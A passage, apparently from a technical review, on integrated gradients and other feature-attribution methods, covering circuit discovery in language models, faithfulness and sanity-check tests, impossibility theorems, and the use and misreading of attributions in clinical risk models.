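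score of c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a_c

Here x and x′ are the original and contrasting prompts, z and z′ are their embeddings, a_c is the component's activation and L is a measure of the output. The formula subtracts the original activation from the contrasting one because the score estimates the effect of replacing the original with the contrast. The path is a straight line between the embeddings, so the activations inside the model needn't change at a constant rate along it, and the scores generally don't add up to the change in the output.

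The contrasting prompt serves as the baseline. It differs from the original only in what the researcher wants to study, so it isn't neutral. If both prompts contain "cabinet", the parts of the model that only process that word get little or no score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that the contrast largely defines the task. For example, a test that replaces the correct name in a sentence with a random one measures how the model chooses between those two names.

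Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using only five steps for the average. They measured faithfulness by replacing the signals on all edges outside the circuit with those from the contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. But on a task of identifying the right name, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on activation patching soon exceeded 0.8.

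In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which covers four tasks and larger models, EAP-IG had the best average results. One of the benchmark's measures is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score about 0.7. On the name task, EAP-IG scored 0.02 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.15 for EAP, but both scored 0.03 for GPT-2 small. On difficult science questions, EAP did slightly better, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG.

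*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams in an open competition improved on these results later that year. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that started from EAP-IG's scores. This raised the result for GPT-2 small on the name task from 1.85 to 2.43, on a measure that rewards circuits for performing the task well. Another team recalculated EAP-IG on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign.

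*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that importance scores vary between inputs even when researchers compute the effect of each intervention exactly, so better integration can't remove all of the variation. Selecting a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges then turns small differences in score into different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a related method, CEAP, finds circuits at least as stable and about as faithful as those from EAP-IG.

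Other methods now achieve similar results without averaging gradients along a path. *RelP* (2025) replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation and matches the faithfulness of IG in circuits built from learned features, with less computation. The method in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses neither path averaging nor a contrasting prompt. It computes gradients for paraphrases of the same prompts and looks for directions that the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, its rankings of attention heads were about as good as those from EAP-IG, or better. Testing the rankings still required contrasting prompts, so the choice of contrast still affects which method looks best.

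## Testing whether the attributions describe the model

An attribution is faithful if it describes what the model does. This is hard to test because the correct attributions for a trained network aren't known. Neither completeness, which IG satisfies from every baseline, nor agreement with human judgement can establish whether an attribution is faithful.

One way to check attributions against known answers is to generate data in which known features determine the label. But Jang and colleagues point out that a network trained on such data may not use those features. In their test on the Switch-Feature dataset, Extrmask and ContraLSP, which learn a mask over the important cells, were best at recovering the features that determined the label. Yet removing their highest-ranked cells changed the network's predictions less than removing those chosen by IG or TIMING. These results can't show whether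 the masks found features that the network hardly used or the removal test is at fault.

Sarpong and Commey describe a more careful version for text by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirm that the trained model uses it. A good attribution method should then rank that word near the top. The test gives a reliable answer only for the planted feature.

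### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests used in earlier comparisons don't require knowing the correct attributions, but their results depend on how many features the researchers remove at once. In the example F = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 6. Scores of 6 and 6 would match the single removals but add up to 12 for the joint removal, so no pair of additive scores fits all three effects. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that none of the methods it compares can predict the effect of removing feature sets of every size, unless the model behaves linearly. In one of its image examples, IG identified more influential pixels than occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, but only after about 20 pixels had been removed.

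To reduce the effect of unrealistic inputs, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains a new model on the altered data and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. But because ROAR tests the new model instead of the original, it can make a correct attribution look wrong. If two blood tests carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that one hardly affects the retrained network, which can switch to the other.

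The tests also give conflicting results. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness scores correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method that ranks highest on one score often ranks lowest on another.

### The replacement value is also a baseline

A deletion test has to replace the removed value with another, which raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂, the input is (5, 4) and the average input is (4, 1). Replacing each feature with zero lowers the output by 5 and 4, so x₁ matters more. Replacing each with its average lowers the output by 1 and 3, so x₂ matters more. IG gives 5 and 4 from a zero baseline and 1 and 3 from an average baseline. Each version scores perfectly on the test that shares its baseline, so the test can't show which baseline is better.

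In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues compared three replacement values on MIMIC-III, using an LSTM network and the SWING attribution method throughout. They used a generative model's error to measure how unrealistic the altered records were, since the error is larger for records unlike the real ones. CPD is the cell-removal score from the TIMING and SWING tests.

| Replacement | CPD | Out-of-distribution score |
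|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Last earlier value | 12.98 | 0.093 |

Replacing values with zeros more than doubles the CPD without improving the explanation. Kim and colleagues conclude that unrealistic records exaggerate the changes in the prediction, so their main tests carry earlier values forward instead.

Carrying values forward is not neutral either. If a patient's lactate has been high for ten hours, replacing the latest reading with the previous one has little or no effect, even if the high lactate explains most of the risk. The test therefore works better for explanations of recent changes than for explanations of a high risk.

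The replacement value also affects how methods compare. When Jang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the cells in MIMIC-III records with zeros, TIMING had a CPD of 0.597, IG 0.549 and Gradient SHAP 0.522. When they used averages instead, TIMING's lead over Gradient SHAP disappeared, with both at 0.250 and IG at 0.243. The gap between IG and Gradient SHAP is within the standard error in both cases. Researchers who publish a deletion score should try several replacement values, including one that matches none of the baselines they are comparing.

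### Effects that cancel out

Many tests remove all the top-ranked features together and measure the change in the prediction once. Jang and colleagues noticed that this lets positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 50 per cent. Removing feature A lowers it by 30 points, removing B raises it by 30, and removing either C or D lowers it by 10. A method that correctly ranks A and B first scores zero, because removing both leaves the risk at 50 per cent, while a method that ranks C and D first scores 20.

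Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) avoids this by removing the features one at a time and adding up the sizes of the changes:

CPD(x) = Σₖ ‖F(x↑ₖ) − F(x↑ₖ₊₁)‖₁, with k from 0 to K − 1

Here x↑ₖ is the input without its k highest-ranked features, ignoring the sign of the attributions. F is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars add up the absolute changes over the classes. In the example, the changes in risk add up to 60 points for A and B and 20 for C and D. (With two classes, CPD is twice as large because the probability of survival changes too.)

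Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but starts with the lowest-ranked features:

CPP(x) = Σₖ ‖F(x↓ₖ) − F(x↓ₖ₊₁)‖₁, with k from 0 to K − 1

A good method has a high CPD and a low CPP.

Jang and colleagues used a network that predicts death from MIMIC-III records to compare CPD with an older score, the share of predictions that stay the same when the top tenth of the cells is removed all at once.

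| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD, 50 cells (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| IG, ranked by signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| IG, ranked by absolute value | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

The two IG rows use the same attributions. Removing the most positive cells first pushes the prediction in one direction, and this alone improves the older score from 0.974 to 0.855. Extrmask beats IG ranked by absolute value on the older score, but IG does much better on CPD. The masking methods tended to give no importance to features that count against the prediction, and the older score doesn't penalise this.

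The same researchers proposed CPD and TIMING, so TIMING's small lead needs independent confirmation. IG's advantage over Extrmask is much larger, and the researchers did not invent IG.

CPD also has a weakness, because a ranking can score higher just by making the prediction swing back and forth. Suppose the predicted risk is σ(z), and two features each add 2 to z while two others each subtract 2, so the risk is 0.5. All four features are equally important. Alternating between removing a positive feature and a negative one gives absolute changes in risk that add up to 1.52. Removing both positive features first gives only 0.96, because the sigmoid flattens as the risk approaches zero. Jang and colleagues warn against using signs to arrange features in this way.

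Kim and colleagues add that CPD does not depend on the order of the features within the top group or the sizes of their attributions, so they also report the correlation between each attribution and the change caused by removing its cell. For changes over one hour in MIMIC-III, this correlation was only moderate even for the best method, SWING (0.40), and was 0.17 for IG.

Extrmask also had a higher CPD than TIMING and IG in that study. These explanations concern changes in the prediction, and the test carries earlier values forward, so the result doesn't contradict the table above. But it shows that gradient methods don't beat masks in every test.

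### Randomising the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the input, by replacing its learned weights with random ones. If an explanation stays the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this argument in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, and found similar explanations for trained and random networks.

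Two of IG's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied in *A Note about*, which examined IG on handwritten digits with a black baseline. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit match this baseline, so IG gives them zero attribution for any network. The workshop paper had discarded the signs of the attributions, which put these pixels at the bottom of both rankings and produced a rank correlation of nearly 1.

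When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Some correlation remained because IG multiplies the average slope by the pixel's change from the baseline, which is the same for both networks. When they restored the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero even with every pixel included. They added that the workshop paper had not shown IG to be untrustworthy, but that their own results did not prove it trustworthy either.

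Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took up these objections in a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which became a standard reference. It describes two tests:

- The weight test replaces the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the explanations before and after.
- The label test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compares its explanations with those of the original.

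Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, guided back-propagation failed it, and the result for IG was mixed. On the image network Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and correlations that ignored signs stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for IG after randomising only the last layer.

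IG therefore responds to what the network has learned, but someone looking at a picture of the attributions may not notice. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the factor x − x′, which reproduces the shape of the input. They warn that if a network were trained on shuffled labels, an analyst could still mistake its IG picture for a legitimate explanation. The same could happen with a colour-coded table of a patient's measurements, where extreme values stand out whatever the network does with them.

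*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that the weight test favours noisy methods. Random noise gets an almost perfect score because two noise pictures have nothing in common. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. A faithful explanation should then give the lake a low attribution both before and after randomisation, but the test penalises that similarity.

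Binder and colleagues also found that guided back-propagation, which does badly on the weight test, did much better than IG on a deletion test that replaced parts of the picture with blurred versions. The deletion test has its own faults, so this result doesn't prove guided back-propagation right, but it does show that the two tests measure different things.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the weight test depends on the task. Guided back-propagation also passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to an image network as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings. A clear failure is a reason to investigate, but passing rules out only the crudest fault.

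### Limits on what attributions can guarantee

People often use attributions to guess what would happen if a feature changed, for instance whether a lower temperature would reduce a patient's predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, such as IG and Shapley values, can't guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

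A model with one feature shows why. Take a patient with a temperature of 102°F and a baseline of 98°F, and consider two models:

- In the first, the risk is 10 per cent at 98°F, rises steadily to 40 per cent at 102°F and continues to rise.
- In the second, the risk rises from 10 per cent at 98°F to 50 per cent at 101°F, then falls to 40 per cent at 102°F and continues to fall.

Completeness gives the temperature an attribution of 30 points in both models. But a slightly higher temperature would raise the risk in the first and lower it in the second, so we can't tell from the attribution which will happen. Two models that behave identically near 102°F can also get different attributions because they differ at 98°F.

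The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

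Now suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether the output rises or falls near the input. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising a falling model, over all such models, and the specificity the lowest probability of recognising a rising one. The theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all. The plain gradient shows this correctly if the neighbourhood is small enough, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

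This is a worst-case result, and training may seldom produce the worst models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments with five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and tested whether attributions predicted how the model's output would change. IG and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

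Part of IG's poor result comes from how the experiment used the attributions. The researchers predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution exceeded a threshold. This fails even for F(x) = x when x is below the baseline, because the attribution is negative but raising x still raises the output. One baseline was the average of each feature, so many values lay below it. The other was each feature's minimum, which avoids this error and generally did better. Dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from its baseline would also avoid the error for a linear model. The theorem isn't affected, because it covers every way of using the attribution.

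*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but identifies exceptions. Common explanations are uninformative without assumptions about the model. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small, and Shapley values are informative if the model is a shallow decision tree. Anyone using an attribution to predict the effect of a change therefore needs separate evidence that the model is simple enough.

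The theorem does not make the attributions wrong, since temperature does account for a 30-point difference between 98°F and 102°F in both models. The theorem also doesn't apply when the baseline lies within the neighbourhood of interest, which can happen with a carry-forward baseline if a measurement has changed only a little.

Running the model at another temperature is a safer way to find out what it would do there than inferring it from the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such runs give a reliable answer if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 per cent of the models whose output changes by more than 1 per cent when the input changes by 5 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical only for a specific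 question about a few of them.

### Small changes in the input

An explanation can change abruptly even when the prediction hardly changes. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks by Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues, who altered pictures almost invisibly and greatly changed the attributions while keeping the prediction nearly the same. In a ReLU network, the output is continuous, but its slopes change abruptly from one linear piece to the next.

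IG attributions can also jump between nearby inputs, as the example of min(x₁, x₂) showed. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁ at (1.00, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1.00).

Yeh and colleagues measure this instability with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by at most a distance r:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

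Here φ(x) is the list of attributions at x. A low value doesn't establish that the attributions describe the model, since a method that gave every patient the same attributions would score zero. In the example, IG's attributions correctly show which feature determines the maximum, and a smoother explanation would hide the switch. But if the difference between the two values is smaller than the measurement error, a doctor shouldn't attach any meaning to their ranking.

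Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no full ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across models. For example, if two kidney tests rise and fall together, one network may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. Averaging the attributions over several networks gives a more stable ranking, but that ranking no longer describes the one network the hospital uses.

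### Jumps and gaps in critical care

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) looked for unstable explanations. Their network uses 231 features to predict, every five minutes, whether a patient in intensive care will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. They applied 14 explanation methods to the records of two patients and inspected the results by eye.

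Yadav and Subbian compared each patient's attributions at two consecutive steps. They expected little to change in five minutes, but the attributions from IG and related methods differed considerably. These methods also gave most of the attribution to the current measurements and almost none to earlier ones. Temporal Integrated Gradients, in the version from the Time Interpret library, concentrated on one or two features and gave them nearly the same score throughout the stay. Yadav and Subbian prefer learned masks such as DynaMask and ExtremalMask (called Extrmask in the earlier tests), whose scores changed smoothly and rose before the onset of failure.

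The jumps and gaps would make IG hard to use in this setting, but they don't show that it described the network incorrectly. The network may depend mostly on the latest measurements, and its response to them may change between steps. DynaMask's training also rewards smoothness over time, so its smooth scores are partly a product of the method. The study didn't test whether removing the highlighted measurements changed the predictions. When Jang and colleagues ran such a test on MIMIC-III, DynaMask's CPD was 0.052, below Extrmask's and far below IG's.

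The choice of time steps is also a problem. Yadav and Subbian describe both patients as already in circulatory failure at the steps they compared, but the prediction task covers only patients who are not, so the network may have been unreliable at those steps. Repeating the comparison for many patients before the onset of failure, with the change in predicted risk shown next to the attributions, would help to show whether the explanation or the model is unstable.

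## Explaining a prediction for one patient

A doctor who asks why a patient is at risk may be comparing that patient with the average patient on the ward, a healthy person, a similar patient who recovered, or the same patient a day earlier. Each comparison gives IG a different baseline, and the choice can change which laboratory result ranks first in the explanation.

A hypothetical patient has long-standing kidney disease, a creatinine of 3 mg/dl and a lactate of 4 mmol/l. A hypothetical model's risk score is 10 points per unit of creatinine plus 4 points per unit of lactate, so this patient scores 46. Because the model is linear, each input's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value.

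| Reference | Creatinine | Lactate | Score | Attribution of creatinine | Attribution of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient on the ward | 1.2 | 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Healthy person | 0.9 | 1.0 | 13 | 21 | 12 |
| Similar patient who recovered | 2.7 | 2.5 | 37 | 3 | 6 |
| Same patient yesterday | 3.0 | 1.5 | 36 | 0 | 10 |

With the average patient as the baseline, creatinine is the main reason for the high score. With yesterday's values as the baseline, lactate accounts for the whole rise of 10 points and creatinine for none of it. Both explanations are correct. The first may help a doctor decide which patients on the ward to watch most closely, but it mostly reflects a diagnosis the doctor already knows. The second shows what has changed and may need treatment today.

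A healthy baseline gives weight to almost every abnormality, so the explanation for a hospital patient tends to be a long list of them. Using a similar patient who recovered as the baseline removes the shared illness from the explanation, but the model may have given that patient a high risk too. If it predicted a risk of 60 per cent, comparing them with another high-risk patient would leave little difference in risk to explain. Merrick and Taly avoided this problem in their loan example by choosing baselines according to the model's decision. The equivalent in a hospital would be to choose similar patients to whom the model gave a low risk.

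Merrick and Taly's procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", starts with the choice of references. The user states a contrastive question, which determines the group of references. The software then computes attributions against a sample from that group and summarises them with their uncertainty. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the 95 per cent interval for the attribution to the hour of the day was −36 to 15 rentals with 100 random references, and 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Merrick and Taly used Shapley values, but the same interval can be computed for IG averaged over reference patients. A hospital that samples its references should check that the top-ranked reason doesn't depend on which patients were sampled.

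### Baselines in recent clinical studies

Researchers now apply IG to many kinds of hospital model, but they often don't state the baseline they used. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues, 2026) predicts each day whether a patient who has received a donor's blood stem cells will die within a week. *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport* (Kapur, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a critically ill child will deteriorate in the next 15 minutes of transfer between hospitals. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Kotula, Martin and colleagues, 2025) predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, partly from medical terms in doctors' and nurses' notes. The table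 compares these studies with the transformer by Du and colleagues, which reads coded health records.

| Study | Baseline | How the scores were combined | Who saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rucks and colleagues | Not stated in the methods | Averaged over five models, then over days or patients | One transplant physician, for 20 cases |
| Kapur and colleagues | Not stated in the methods | Absolute values per feature, for one time window or the whole test set | Readers of the article |
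| Kotula and colleagues | Not stated in the methods | Signed sums over time steps and 5,000 patients, weighted by rarity | Readers of the article |
| Du and colleagues | All-zero embedding | One score per code, then the spread of scores over patients | Readers of the article |

The omission matters most in the transplant study, because Rucks and colleagues did not rescale their 22 laboratory values. A baseline of zero, a common software default, would represent blood without sodium, potassium or haemoglobin. Average values would be a far more sensible baseline, but readers can't tell which one they used. They also apply Temporal Saliency Rescaling, which normally masks values with zeros, so the same question applies there.

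Kapur and colleagues standardised their vital signs, so zero would represent a typical value. But their model also receives an indicator of whether each sign was measured. Invasive blood pressure, which requires a line in an artery, was not recorded in 64 per cent of the transports. The researchers kept this information because a team's decision not to insert a line suggests that the child's circulation is stable. In one child with a predicted risk of respiratory deterioration of 0.91, arterial blood pressure was among the most influential features. Depending on the baseline for the indicators, its attribution could reflect the pressure itself or partly the presence of the line.

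### Adding up scores over time and over patients

With one reading per second, a 15-minute window contains 900 values for each vital sign, so someone has to combine their scores before a doctor can use them. Kapur and colleagues first take the absolute value of each score, because positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel out and make an influential feature look unimportant.

Suppose the heart rate's scores add up to +12 points at some moments and −9 at others. The signed total is 3 and the absolute total is 21. The signed total is the heart rate's share of the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, so the cancellation isn't necessarily an error. In a model that responds to trends, as in the earlier lactate example, the scores for early and late readings have opposite signs. The absolute total shows that the model responded a good deal to the heart rate, but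 not in which direction. Showing the positive and negative totals side by side would preserve both the size and the direction of the response.

Absolute values also prevent random fluctuations from cancelling, so when software adds them up over time, a noisy signal with 900 readings can outrank a fact such as age, which enters the model once. Kapur and colleagues report that vital signs contributed more than static facts. The attributions alone would be weaker evidence for this, but the accuracy figures support it independently. A respiratory model with only vital signs had an AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.669 for one with only static facts.

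Attributions for individual patients can be combined into a global explanation. For each medical term, Kotula and colleagues add up the signed attributions over all time steps and patients, then multiply the sum by log(N/n), where N is the number of hospital stays in the sample and n is the number in which the term appears. A term found in 10 of 5,000 stays gets about nine times the weight of a term found in half of them, and a term found in every stay scores zero, whatever its effect. Du and colleagues instead reduce the scores of rare codes. Either choice can be reasonable, but the two could rank the same codes very differently, and neither produces a share of any patient's predicted risk.

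An average attribution may also be unlike the attribution for any single reference. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Averaged over all references, education had an attribution of −0.01. They then sorted the references into five groups, putting references that produced similar attributions together. Education had an attribution of +0.08 relative to a group with 28 per cent of the references and −0.47 relative to a group with 2 per cent.

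Even for one patient, averaging scores over time can be misleading. For one of the transplant patients, who had two periods of rising risk, an average over the whole stay would have blurred two different problems. On day 13 the highest scores included lactate dehydrogenase and creatinine, which fits tissue damage and failing kidneys. By day 68, two enzymes that suggest liver or bile duct trouble had become more important, and the patient died the next day. Averaging across patients also loses information. Du and colleagues reduce this loss by plotting, for each code, the median attribution and the range that contains 68 per cent of the scores, so that a doctor can see whether a code has a similar effect in most patients or raises the risk in some and lowers it in others.

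### How clinicians respond to explanations

It is hard to say what makes an explanation good if its only purpose is to give people a reason. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim to ask people to judge the quality of explanations. Most clinical evidence on IG consists of such judgments, including the ratings of alerts by Hardt and colleagues.

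The physician who reviewed the transplant cases had more than three decades of experience and found the explanations generally understandable and medically plausible. But the models gave high scores to urea and total protein, while the physician often paid more attention to white blood cells and platelets. As with the alert ratings, the physician's agreement or disagreement doesn't show whether the attributions describe the model accurately.

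Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, ran a larger comparison with 39 nurses and physicians from two American university hospital systems. The participants judged five synthetic patients, which the researchers made by altering real records. An LSTM network had predicted a high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants first listed the five features they considered the most important signs of risk. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise the list after each:

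- An IG attribution ranked the measurements by their scores. The baseline was the median of 100 randomly chosen training patients.
- A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to change, and how, for the predicted risk to leave the top 5 per cent.
- A rule gave a set of conditions, such as a lactate above 1.4 at a certain hour, that were enough to keep the prediction in the top 5 per cent almost regardless of the other values.

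Participants rated each explanation on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The table gives the average ratings and the average number of changes to the list of five.

| Measure | IG attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Participant understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
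| Changes to the list of five | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

IG came first on every measure, but its lead in the ratings was only about 0.2 points after adjusting for differences between participants and cases. When participants rated each type in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types together, and 30 preferred attributions that showed only the top few features. Physicians considered explanations more important after the exercise than before, while the nurses' opinion didn't change.

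Counting changes probably favours IG, because the task was to rank features and an attribution is already a ranking of features. The IG display also contained five to seven features, while the counterfactuals contained three to five. A change to the list is not necessarily an improvement, because there was no correct list to compare it with.

All five patients were meant to be at high risk, and a doctor had confirmed that they appeared to be, so the study couldn't show whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led to worse decisions when the model was wrong. Greater trust is useful only if the prediction is reliable. In the zebra study of concept scores, too, local explanations helped mainly with pictures the network had classified correctly.

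An older study by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, measured accuracy instead of opinions. It tested IG on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to grade eye damage from diabetes. (The study is often cited under its first author, Rory Sayres.) Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images without help, with the model's predictions, or with the predictions and an IG heat map (an early abstract gives nine ophthalmologists and 1,804 images). According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2020 review, grading was more accurate overall with predictions and heat maps than with predictions alone or no help. Grading took longer at first but became faster with practice, and the ophthalmologists' confidence rose.

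For patients without the disease, however, assistance made the grading less accurate. This may be because a heat map always highlights some part of the picture, even in a healthy eye, and a doctor can mistake the highlighted area for damage. Hospital tests of explanations should therefore include healthy patients and false alarms.

### What an attribution says about cause and treatment

An attribution supports the claim that a feature's difference from the baseline moved the model's score. Other evidence is needed to show that the feature helped cause the illness or that changing it would help the patient, though readers can easily infer both from an attribution.

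Hardt and colleagues illustrate the difference with the patient mentioned earlier, whose normal volume of 500 ml per breath raised the predicted risk. Hospitals record this volume only for patients on ventilators, but that doesn't fully explain the association with high risk, which remained when the researchers compared only patients with breathing tubes. Doctors can set a ventilator to deliver a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, or a fixed pressure, in which case the volume varies. They choose a fixed volume more often for serious cases and may switch to pressure as the patient improves. A reading of 500 ml is therefore a sign of how ill the doctors think the patient is.

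If a model has learned this pattern, integrated gradients may correctly assign a positive attribution to the 500 ml. But the volume didn't make the patient ill, and setting the ventilator to 450 ml might lower the predicted risk without helping the patient. Choosing a better reference patient doesn't make the attribution causal, because comparing the patient only with others on ventilators removes one misleading difference but leaves the other.

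The study by Brown and colleagues contains a more dangerous example. In one sample explanation, the amount of oxygen a patient was receiving had a high IG score, and the counterfactual listed less oxygen among the changes that would lower the predicted risk. This may describe the model accurately, since patients who need less oxygen are usually less ill, but reducing a patient's oxygen because of it could kill them.

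Similar markers appear in the other studies. "Nothing by mouth" was among the terms most predictive of deterioration in the model by Kotula and colleagues, although staff often withhold food because a patient is already ill or about to have a procedure. In the asthma model by Du and colleagues, albuterol inhalers scored high as predictors of worsening disease. Patients use these inhalers to relieve symptoms, so frequent use is a sign of poorly controlled asthma, and taking the inhaler away would be a mistake.

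Whether a patient had a laboratory test can also be predictive, regardless of the result. Du and colleagues tested this by training a version of their model that included which tests a patient had but not the results. The AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.698 for predicting low blood sodium, where the results mattered a great deal, but only from 0.682 to 0.676 for predicting loss of asthma control. A high attribution for a blood test in the asthma model may therefore largely reflect where and why a doctor ordered it. Du and colleagues recommend treating these laboratory findings as hypotheses.

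To explain the illness and not only the model, researchers have to add causal knowledge that the model doesn't contain. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) distinguishes these two purposes for Shapley values. Researchers can explain the model by replacing each missing feature independently of the others, but to explain the underlying causes they need at least a partial ordering of which variables can affect which others. For example, an infection can raise a patient's temperature, but lowering the temperature doesn't cure the infection. Even with a correct causal ordering, researchers usually need a trial to establish that a particular treatment works.

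Hardt and colleagues reduced the risk of misreading by limiting their explanations to vital signs and an approved list of laboratory tests. This excludes drugs such as norepinephrine, but it doesn't eliminate the risk, because the ventilator volume is also a measurement.
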